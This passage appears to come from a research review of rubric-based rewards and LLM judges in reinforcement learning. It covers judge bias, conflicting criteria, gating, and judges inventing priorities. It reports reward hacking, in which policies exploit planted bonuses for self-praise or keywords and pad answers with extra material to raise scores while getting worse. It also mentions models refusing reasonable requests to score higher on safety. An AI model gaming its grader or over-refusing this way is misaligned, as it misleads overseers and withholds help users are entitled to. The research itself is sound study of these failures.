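| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| HealthBench | Fixed structure | – | never |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 0.86 | step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
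| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | – | never |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. On each dataset, features with lower ratios took longer to spread. Six runs are a small basis for a general rule, but the order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus in some of them.

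The covariance calculation suggests why. If a share p of answers has the feature, the covariance between the feature and the total reward is

Cov(rubric score, feature) + 0.5 × p(1 − p)

The first term is negative when good answers tend to lack the feature, as with self-praise, and then works against the bonus. The second term is tiny while the feature is rare. It is 0.005 when 1% of answers have the feature and 0.105 when 30% do, so a rare feature spreads slowly at first and then much faster. This fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the policy never exploited two of the biases, blessings in instruction-following tasks and the fixed structure in medical answers, because those features are rare there. The policy might have exploited them in a longer run.

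Once exploitation began, use of the feature usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed structure on VerInstruct, which seems to have spread more slowly because it was harder to produce. When asked directly, the untrained model produced that structure correctly only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Exploitation also left the policies worse at the task than training without a planted bias, which raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. It rose only slightly with the other bonuses, to 44.4 for particular words and 43.2 for blessings. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model compares two answers, some of these policies showed little or no decline. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model comparing the answers also favored the rewarded features.

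The planted bonus is more reliable than most real biases because the second judge checks only for that feature. A real judge might credit self-praise only occasionally, so the policy might take longer to exploit it or never do so. The experiments are most informative about the order in which a policy finds weaknesses and how long a run can look healthy before exploitation begins. In two of the six runs, exploitation began only after more than 450 steps. An AI agent that searched the training logs without knowing the bias identified when exploitation began to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined a few answers at fixed steps missed three of the six cases.

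### Same rubric, different judge

If policies adapt to the judge's habits, changing the judge should change the result even when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical prompts and rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues with five different judges. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. GPT-4o-mini graded the final policies on HealthBench, and GLM-5.3-Flash, which was not a training judge, regraded most of them. The length figures come from a test on 1,000 conversations with answers capped at 1,024 tokens.

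| Training judge | HealthBench score | Regraded score | Average length (characters) | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | – | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.309 | 0.290 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | – | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 3,869 | 42.9% |

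The gain over the untrained model was about twice as large with the best judge as with the worst. The ranking of the judges is less certain. GPT-4o-mini tied for first when it graded the policy trained on its own scores, but fell clearly behind DeepSeek in the regrading. In science, training with DeepSeek as the judge produced the lowest GPQA Diamond score of the five, 34.5%, against a best of 40.6%. When Liu and colleagues retested one policy per judge with the answer options in ten different orders, the range narrowed to between 36.1% and 38.4%.

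GPT-4o-mini's good result seems to conflict with the findings of Mahmoud and colleagues, where a policy trained with it as the judge went wrong. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues trained for only 100 steps. After 100 steps in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the weak-judge policy was still improving and was only about one point behind on HealthBench.

Answer length varied even more with the choice of judge. On the capped test, nearly every answer from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached the length limit, and the policy scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. In the main test, which had a much higher limit, it scored 0.322. A developer comparing judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the limit. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run shortened its answers to an average of 1,815 characters, and its score on the capped test was 0.314,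 compared with 0.296 without the penalty.

### Why averaging two judges isn't enough

Averaging the marks of two judges helped less than using the better judge alone. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's marks, it scored 0.307, compared with 0.296 for Gemini alone and 0.338 for DeepSeek alone.

Averaging two judges' scores works well against random errors, because the judges rarely make the same one on the same answer, but it only dilutes a systematic error. Suppose one judge passes every answer that opens with "In simple terms" and the other grades correctly. A dense answer with the opener earns an average of 0.5, while a dense answer without it earns 0. The policy still gains by adding the phrase, and the better judge's signal is weaker than it would be alone.

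Liu and colleagues did better by dropping answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. When the judges' two marks differed by more than 30% of the scale, they replaced the answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. This made the answer's advantage zero, so the policy learned nothing from it.

Dropping disputed answers could help because it stops the policy from learning from one judge's most lenient marks. In further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the method dropped a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher mark to 99.61% of those it dropped. One disputed answer argued that overriding a child's refusal to donate bone marrow could be justified, although the rubric required it to state that the refusal should not be overridden. GPT-4o-mini gave the answer 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. Clearer wording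 would hardly have helped, because the criterion was already explicit.

The size of the benefit is uncertain.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench, all answers | HealthBench, disputed answers dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, plain average | – | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, with DeepSeek used only to find disputes | 0.339 | 0.342 |

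Liu and colleagues got their best result by also using each judge's confidence. They computed an average mark from the probabilities each judge gave to the possible marks, and gave more weight to a judge whose probabilities were concentrated on one mark. Without this step, training with the same two judges produced a worse policy than training with either judge alone, even with the disputed answers dropped.

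The score also changed more with the threshold than one would expect. On the capped test with Gemini and DeepSeek, the 30% threshold raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but thresholds of 25% and 35% lowered it to 0.301 and 0.273. The 35% threshold dropped only about 2% of answers, so the four-point fall looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of dropping answers. Liu and colleagues repeated their science runs with five random seeds, and the best two-judge method's lead over the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406) was not statistically significant in those runs.

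Dropping answers the judges disagree on also can't help with an error that both judges make. If both wrongly pass "In simple terms", the answer keeps its reward. Shared errors may be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

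## What happens when two criteria cannot both be met?

A rubric can contain two criteria that no answer can meet at once, even if the judge applies each one correctly. The usual weighted sum then gives a higher reward for meeting the criterion with more weight. If the weights are equal, meeting either one earns the same reward, and the policy mostly behaves as it did before training. The rubric's author may not have intended either outcome.

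### Contradiction, tension and overlap

Two criteria *contradict* each other if no answer can meet both. "Names another painkiller" and "names no painkiller except ibuprofen" are an extreme case, because every answer meets exactly one of them. If each is worth four points, every answer gets four points from the pair. GRPO only compares answers within a group, so the pair has no effect on training. If one is worth four points and the other three, the pair has the same effect as the four-point criterion would have alone if it were worth one point.

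Criteria are in *tension* if an answer can meet both, but meeting one makes the other harder to meet. For example, the criterion "Is clear" is in tension with one that demands detailed pharmacology. An answer that meets both earns the highest reward, but GRPO can reinforce it only after sampling it. If one answer in a hundred does, 92% of groups of eight sampled answers will contain no such answer, and the policy may learn to neglect one criterion to meet the other. Shan and Shao call this *criterion bleeding*. Their example is a model that refuses reasonable requests to score higher on safety.

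Criteria *overlap* if they count one requirement twice. "Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor" and "recommends professional advice before taking ibuprofen" are nearly the same criterion, and a weighted sum gives that requirement the weight of both. Overlap can decide which side of a conflict earns more points, though it isn't a conflict itself. Suppose a rubric gives four points for detail about each class of tablet and four for brevity. Adding two points for "names the main classes of tablet" would make detail worth six points to brevity's four, perhaps without the rubric's author noticing.

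### A worked conflict

The original ibuprofen rubric gives 10 points in total for the blood pressure warning, the advice and clarity. If it also had two criteria worth four points each, "explains the interaction for each class of blood pressure tablet" and "uses at most 30 words", no answer could meet both, because there are too many classes to cover in 30 words. The highest possible reward would be 14/18, or 0.78. A detailed answer could earn it, and so could a short one: "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so ask your pharmacist or doctor before taking it with your tablets."

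Suppose the starting policy explains every class in 30% of its answers, stays within 30 words in 5%, and never does both, and that detailed and short answers do equally well on the other three criteria. The table applies the exponential tilt, in which 1/b measures how strongly training favors high-scoring answers, first with equal weights and then with the word-limit criterion worth five points.

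| 1/b | Detailed (weights 4 and 4) | Short (4 and 4) | Detailed (weights 4 and 5) | Short (4 and 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| 10 | 71% | 12% | 65% | 18% |
| 34 | 86% | 14% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 86% | 14% | 3% | 97% |

With equal weights, the tilt multiplies the probability of both kinds of answer by the same factor, so the ratio stays at its original six to one however weak the penalty is. With unequal weights, the answers that meet the heavier criterion dominate as the penalty approaches zero, but at 1/b = 10, detailed answers still outnumber short ones by more than three to one. An author who raised the word limit's weight to five points and trained with that penalty might conclude that the change had hardly worked. With a much weaker penalty, the same one-point difference would make almost all answers short.

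GRPO may not follow the tilt exactly. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) points out that GRPO can't distinguish the two kinds of answer by their rewards. But it samples the more common kind more often, so it could increase the imbalance beyond six to one. About two-thirds of groups of eight from the starting policy would contain no short answer, and the word limit would have no effect in those groups.

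*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyzes GRPO's updates when no answer can earn both the main reward and an auxiliary reward. The safe weights depended on the starting policy. In its experiments, changing the weights affected when the auxiliary reward took over, but not the final outcome of training. *GDPO* (2026) similarly reports that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often optimizes for the easier one regardless of the weights.

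An author can also set a priority without having a particular conflict in mind. Gunjal and colleagues instructed their rubric-writing model to label safety checks "essential" and any criterion about conciseness "optional". Every rubric written from those instructions therefore gives conciseness a low priority, even when a patient wants a quick answer. Shan and Shao warn that the way a developer combines criteria can conceal whose values dominate.

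### How easy criteria make up for a vital one

Criteria can compete even when an answer could meet them all. Under a weighted sum, an answer that misses a vital criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this *compensation* and attributes much of the damage in its medical runs to it. In one case, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text.

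The paper argues that training leads there because the average reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities of meeting each criterion. Raising any of these probabilities by one percentage point therefore adds the same reward per unit of weight, however hard the criterion is to meet. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water may carry equal weight, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while almost any model can add the reminder. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of what GRPO will do.

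It does predict that training should do the most harm where easy additions raise the score most. To check this, the researchers extended their test of edited answers from medicine to four domains. Besides naming a relevant item without discussing it, they tried adding correct material that no criterion required. The last column shows how training on the weighted sum changed a separate score for relevance, focus and fit to the user.

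| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding substance | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |

Medicine fits the prediction well, but in science appropriateness fell even though naming an item earned no reward. The paper attributes this to science policies earning reward by adding real but unrequested material. It does not explain why writing policies improved under the same incentive. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the incentive from other differences between the tasks.

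### Grouping criteria that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy called ProRubric, which changes how verdicts combine into a score. Before training, a model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a good answer. For a question about an emergency, the groups might be ruling out danger, working out the cause and deciding what to do next. An answer earns a group's total weight only if it meets every criterion in the group.

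Suppose the blood pressure warning (5 points) and the advice to ask a pharmacist (3 points) form one group, and an answer's chance of giving the advice doesn't depend on whether it gives the warning. Under the usual sum, a policy that always gives the advice averages three points more than one that never does. Under grouping, the difference is eight points times the probability of the warning, which is 0.8 points if the policy gives the warning in 10% of answers and 7.2 if it gives it in 90%. An easy criterion therefore adds little to the average reward until the policy often meets the hard ones in its group.

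ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending in a *failure clause*, which names something that forfeits the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. In the editing test, recommending a needless high-risk test lowered an answer's score by 5.8 points under the rewritten rubric, while the ordinary rubric deducted nothing. The table gives averages over three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model.

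| Training reward | Physician-consensus score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Usual weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
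| All criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Tripling the weight of critical criteria had no effect, even though the same change set the weight of duplicate and formatting criteria to zero. One reason may be that when scores are summed, many low-weight criteria can still outweigh one high-weight criterion.

All-or-nothing credit doesn't seem to be what helped. A version of ProRubric with four levels of credit per group scored 36.3, and a single overall mark did as well as grouping. None of the successful rewards scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. When all the criteria were put into one group, however, about two-thirds of the sampled groups of answers received identical rewards, which gave the policy nothing to learn from.

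With the usual summed reward, a strong KL penalty brought the physician-consensus score back to 49.3, but HealthBench rose only to 28.4, so the policy had mostly stopped learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric collection reached 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, above the untrained model, so the training material did not cause the damage.

ProRubric still left the policy 17 points below the untrained model. Because it adds credit across groups, extra material can still raise the score, and the average answer had grown from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. The measured loss also depends on the judge. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the fall under the usual sum was 8.2 points rather than 28.1. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points of the 11.2-point loss, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

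Missing criteria also contribute. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised the physician-consensus score from 26.0 to 34.2 under the usual sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. Ryu and colleagues had seen almost no benefit from adding two criteria to rubrics that already had about 26. The results may differ because the criterion here carried far more weight, between a fifth and a half of the original total.

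### Making a criterion essential

A stricter rule, the *gate*, withholds the whole reward when an answer fails a criterion marked as essential. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used one to train a 30-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Their reward is a weighted sum, but it becomes zero if an answer

- scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or
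- earns only partial credit, from 0.5 to just under 1, on two or more essential criteria.

In the original ibuprofen rubric, making the blood pressure warning essential would leave answers A and B at 0.8 but reduce C from 0.5 and D from 0.3 to zero. The advantages would become +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. Good advice could no longer make up for a missing warning, but training would treat C, a plain sentence of sound advice, the same as D, which rambles.

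The most information is lost when every answer in a group fails. As with pass-or-fail rewards, the policy then learns nothing from the prompt, even if some answers were much closer to passing than others.

Yu and colleagues reduce the problem by rescaling each criterion's scores within the group before they apply the gate. If every answer fails a criterion, the rescaled scores run from 0 to 0.5. Since 0.5 counts as partial credit, the best of the failing answers can pass the gate if it has full marks on the other essential criteria. The cap at 0.5 keeps it from earning full credit on the criterion it failed. Rescaling helps only when a criterion has graded scores, such as how closely a transcription matches the original, because if every answer scores zero, they all stay at zero.

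Yu and colleagues also limited training to prompts where at least one of eight answers from the untrained model got no credit on an essential criterion. This removes prompts the model always passes, but it can keep those it always fails.

Yu and colleagues' method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on three training sets. Training with only a check of the final answer raised it to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. Yu and colleagues don't report a run without the gate, and the method also adds rubrics, rescaling and programs that check individual criteria, so the gains are weak evidence of the gate's own effect.

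Other gates differ in how much reward they withhold. *CARE* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer violates any of the criteria it adds against reward hacking. In *RUBAS* (2026), breaking a strict rule lowers only the score for that rule's dimension, such as tool use, so the rest of the answer can still earn reward. *GDPO* describes a gate that gives credit for the easier of two objectives only after the harder one reaches a threshold. It reports that ordinary weights work more as intended with this gate.

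### Stated and effective weights

Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *reward gain* as the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion minus the average for answers that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its stated weight times this gain.

Suppose a judge scores each criterion by its estimated probability that the answer meets it. On the criterion about tablet classes, it gives 0.95 to answers that meet it and 0.05 to the rest, a difference of 0.9. It counts words badly, so on the 30-word limit it gives 0.7 to answers within the limit and 0.4 to those over it, a difference of 0.3. Both criteria have a stated weight of four, but multiplying by these differences gives effective weights of 3.6 and 1.2. Detailed answers therefore score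 higher than short ones, instead of tying with them as in the worked example, because the judge counts words badly.

Fan and colleagues measured gains on PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion. With Mistral-7B as a yes-or-no judge, gains averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across criteria. Part of that spread may be chance, because they define each gain using the few answers to one prompt.

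Rescaling every criterion to the same gain made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B's raw scores, the share of prompts whose answers were ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to do the rescaling. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random error in that criterion's scores.

Their remedy, *Dual-Center Clipping*, limits extreme scores instead. For each prompt, it pools the judge's scores for all answers and criteria, splits them into a low cluster and a high one, and finds the median of each. It then raises any score below the low median to that median and lowers any score above the high median to that one, so no criterion can separate two answers by more than the distance between the medians. In the table, Qwen3.6-27B is the judge. The first two columns give the share of prompts for which all answers were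 ranked correctly, and the last gives a writing score for Mistral-7B after GRPO training, averaged over three runs.

| Scores added up | PointRubric | RubricHub-6 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 84.9% | 37.0% | 45.8 |
| Probabilities | 85.1% | 36.1% | 48.5 |
| Yes or no | 62.8% | 17.2% | – |
| Clipped | 85.4% | 42.1% | 52.2 |

The untrained model scored 43.3 on WritingBench, so the gain with clipping was more than three times the gain with raw scores. Fan and colleagues did not train on yes-or-no verdicts, the most common kind of rubric reward. Those verdicts rank badly here partly because they produce many ties, which count as errors in this measure.

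The ranking results also don't cover conflicts, because the correct order depends only on how many criteria each answer meets. If a detailed answer and a short one each meet four of the five ibuprofen criteria, they are tied, and the test leaves that pair out. Because the correct order ignores importance, the test also can't show whether an author's importance weights are good. Fan and colleagues found that the dataset's official weights lowered accuracy in four of ten comparisons, but they measured accuracy against this order.

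The balance between two criteria also depends on how often answers meet each one. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that GRPO's advantage favours rewards with high variance, and corrects for this by rescaling each reward. In the worked conflict, verdicts on detail have a standard deviation of 0.46 and verdicts on the word limit 0.22. Dividing by these would make meeting the word limit worth about twice as much as explaining each class, so short answers would become more common. Once every answer met one criterion or the other, the two standard deviations would be equal and the preference would disappear. Until then, a correction meant to treat both criteria fairly would favour the one that fewer answers met, which the rubric's author hadn't asked for either.

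### Which rules settle a conflict?

Most of these rules carry out a priority that the author has to supply. Applied to the two four-point criteria in the worked conflict, they give these results:

| Rule | Result | Source of the priority |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | Old habits decide | None |
| Sum with unequal weights | The heavier criterion wins if training pushes hard enough | The author's weights |
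| Clipping | Extreme scores have less influence | The author's weights |
| Both criteria in one group | Neither earns anything, nor does any other criterion in the group | None |
| One criterion essential | Answers that fail it earn nothing | The author's label |
| Both criteria essential | Every answer earns nothing | None |

ProRubric tries to resolve contradictions by instructing the model that writes the groups to consult an expert-reviewed reference rubric when deciding what a correct answer should contain. But in all four training sets, that reference was the same list of criteria in another format, so the model had to use its own judgement to choose between the conflicting criteria.

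Yu and colleagues use a check that exposes some contradictions. When they have a trustworthy reference answer, their rubric-writing model must confirm that the answer meets every essential criterion. If it does, those criteria can't contradict each other. If the answer fails one, that criterion counts as a mistake in the rubric, but the rubric's author still has to decide whether to drop it, reword it or make it optional.

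Evidence can settle a conflict without a stated priority if one side is factually right. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to interpret behaviour, such as whether "Nice job" is praise or sarcasm. For each pair of competing answers, a frozen copy of the starting model writes tests that would favour one over the other, such as whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The copy then checks these tests against the recording or transcript, and only the best-supported answer earns the main reward. On PrefEval, a test of how well a model handles a user's preferences, this method scored 75.4%, compared with 56.5% for fixed rubrics in the style of Gunjal and colleagues. The margin was much smaller on a test about people's intentions, 58.5% against 55.6%.

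The same approach could decide between detail and brevity if the patient had asked for short answers earlier in the conversation. If the patient has said nothing about length, the choice between a full explanation and 30 words still depends on which matters more.

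## What does a judge do when the rubric sets no priorities?

When criteria conflict, a weighted sum uses its weights to settle the result, and a gate uses its list of essential criteria. A judge that gives one overall mark, or picks the better of two answers, has to weigh the criteria itself. The rubric may support more than one verdict if it doesn't rank them. Judges often pick a winner anyway, usually the answer that does better on more criteria, and they don't always explain why the number of criteria should decide the verdict.

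### When does a rubric determine a winner?

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that a rubric determines a winner only if the same answer wins under every weighting the rubric allows. If a judge picks a winner that the rubric doesn't determine, and doesn't state the extra assumption behind the choice, they call the verdict *silent value completion*. The term describes only the verdict, not the judge's internal process.

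In one example, someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | yes | no | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | yes | no | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | no | yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
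| Uses at most 12 words | no | yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total for A | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Total for B | | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

To apply the test, let x be +1 for a criterion that favours A, −1 for one that favours B and 0 for a tie. A's lead is then

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

A wins if its smallest possible lead over B is above zero, and B wins if A's largest possible lead is below zero. Here A's lead ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner. When the limits on the weights are linear, such as "no criterion counts for more than 40%", a standard optimisation method can find both extremes without trying every weighting.

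If any positive weights are allowed, a judge can rank one answer above another only by *dominance*, meaning that it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rubric writer can settle more cases without choosing exact weights by saying which criteria matter more. In the ibuprofen example, answers A and C both advise asking a pharmacist or doctor, but only A gives the blood pressure warning and only C is clear. If the writer says that the warning matters more than clarity, A wins under every weighting that fits that statement. Pan and colleagues prove that narrowing the allowed weights this way never reverses a verdict that the rubric already supported.

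### Testing judges on known conflicts

A judge that picks a winner when criteria conflict may have set its own priorities, or it may have misread an answer and missed the conflict. To tell these apart, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench from simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, with five criteria that a program can check: correctness, completeness, format, length and use of a required word. They generated four answers to each of 700 tasks and compared every pair for each task, 4,200 pairs in all. In 1,345 pairs, each answer beat the other on at least one criterion. The rest served as controls. In 2,566 of them, one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and in 289 the two answers were equal.

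In one example of conflicting criteria, two answers correctly say whether 66 or 11 is larger. One includes two required facts but exceeds the nine-word limit, while the other stays within the limit but omits one of the facts.

In the main test, the judges received only a list showing which answer, if either, was ahead on each unnamed criterion. The prompt told them to name a winner only if one answer dominated and to label any conflict "underdetermined". It also banned weights, priorities and majority voting. Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, got every control right, but each named winners in some of the conflicts.

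| Judge | Named a winner | Chose the same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% | 0 pairs |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 102 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 62 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 72 |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 176 |

The last column comes from a second run with the two answers swapped. GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer came first in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts, so most of its violations reflect position bias rather than a ranking of the criteria. Across all the judges, 577 choices stayed the same after the swap, and every one went to the answer that was ahead on more criteria, following the majority rule that the prompt had banned. When each answer was ahead on the same number of criteria, no choice stayed the same. Counting criteria and weighting them equally give the same winner, so the test can't show which the judges were doing, if either.

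Developers rarely give a judge such strict instructions. Pan and colleagues also tried an ordinary prompt that showed both answers, asked which was better overall and allowed a tie, but didn't tell the judge to withhold a verdict. On a subset of 849 conflicts, the same six models named a winner 97% to 100% of the time.

### Reasoning helps a judge follow a rule, if it has one

With reasoning on, judges almost never broke the explicit rule against naming a winner when comparisons conflict. Pan and colleagues tested three models on every pattern of five comparisons, in both orders, three formats and three random seeds. Out of 9,720 judgments on conflicts, the models named a winner 2,075 times without reasoning and twice with it. In one of those two, the model identified a four-to-one conflict and still chose the majority side.

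A judge can't deduce a priority that the rubric omits. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 pairs with conflicts, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it named no winner in any of the 400 cases. Without the rule, it was allowed to explain its verdict or answer "underdetermined", but it named a winner in 176 cases (44%). In 119 of the 400 cases (29.8%), it named a winner without stating the assumption that decided its choice. The prompt without the rule also specified a different output format, so the missing rule may not explain the whole change.

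The more one-sided the count of criteria, the more often GPT-6.1-sol named a winner:

| Criteria for each answer | Cases | Named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever one side had more criteria and the judge named a winner, it chose that side. Overlapping criteria can therefore change such a judge's verdict, just as they can change a weighted sum. In an equal-weight example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours. It scores lower than a less informative answer whose recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

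GPT-6.1-sol gave the deciding reason more often when it judged realistic chatbot answers. Without a rule for conflicts, it picked a winner in 36 of the 37 cases where its own scores showed a conflict, and gave the deciding reason in 29.

A judge can also miss a conflict between criteria. In 23 pairs of chatbot answers, four human raters agreed on which answer was better on each of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and different criteria favored different answers. Under the explicit dominance rule, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid cases, and three open-weight reasoning models did so in 54% to 86%. All four models followed the rule in these cases, but they had scored the criteria differently from the raters, so one answer appeared to dominate. Ranking the criteria would not correct such a verdict.

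### Do different judges have different priorities?

Judges can agree on the qualities of two answers but disagree on which answer is better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. The main comparison excluded two judges with severe position bias. When two of the remaining 19 chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, the judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All 19 rated one answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the other more insightful.

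Cao and colleagues then used each judge's overall choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. Each judge's weights were stable across two halves of its data (reliability of 0.91 or more), but the average correlation between judges was only 0.61. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave following instructions more weight than correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness. Different priorities can't explain every dispute, because judges that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

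Listing the important attributes in a rubric did not reliably change these weights. For each judge and dataset, Cao and colleagues wrote the criteria from the six attributes that best predicted the reference verdicts. Qwen3.5-4B's verdicts became more accurate, but its estimated weights moved further from the target. Keeping the attribute comparisons and learning new weights for all 87 attributes from labelled examples raised average agreement with the reference verdicts from 66.5% to 72.0%, with gains for every judge.

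The way criteria are combined can change the result even when the verdict on each criterion is fixed. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had models write lists of principles to explain people's choices between answers, then applied each list in several ways. A model that read the whole list and chose a winner agreed with a majority vote of the separate principles only 73.4% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent reading of the principles, because a model that applied the same principle twice chose the same side only about 80% of the time.

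Applying different rules to the same votes on each principle isolates the effect of the rule. A majority vote and a rule that follows the most accurate applicable principle agreed on 83.4% of pairs, so the choice of rule alone changed about one verdict in six. A judge free to combine the principles as it saw fit predicted people's choices slightly better than a majority vote did (64.5% against 60.7%). That advantage almost disappeared after Clifford and colleagues filtered and rewrote the principles (65.5% against 64.6%), which suggests that the judge had been compensating for a poor list.

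### Contradictory principles in model specifications

AI developers also publish long documents, called model specifications or constitutions, that set out how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when the principles in these documents conflict, using over 300,000 generated requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to present to a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

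Zhang and colleagues scored the answers of twelve models from 0 to 6 on how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. The value that models tended to put first varied by developer. It was ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini models, and efficiency for OpenAI's models and Grok.

When five OpenAI models were tested against OpenAI's own specification, all five failed on 9.7% of the requests where the models disagreed most with one another, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. In some of these cases, the specification's principles conflicted. For example, answering a risky question that had a plausible research use could break a safety principle, while refusing could break the instruction to assume good intentions.

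The exact failure rates are uncertain because the three models that judged compliance by majority vote agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42). If a single objection counted as a failure, the 9.7% rate would become 49.4%. A model can also fail for reasons other than a contradiction, so the rates don't measure how often the specification contradicts itself.

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) explains that each section of OpenAI's specification has an authority level, and that when principles conflict, the one from the higher level takes precedence. This ranking can't resolve a conflict between two principles at the same level.

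Constitutions can also shift some values more than others. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics questions under four constitutions. Scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice changed most, while scores for beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, were already high and barely changed. No constitution improved every principle, but that isn't strong evidence of a trade-off because beneficence scores had little room to improve.

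### When criteria come from people who want different things

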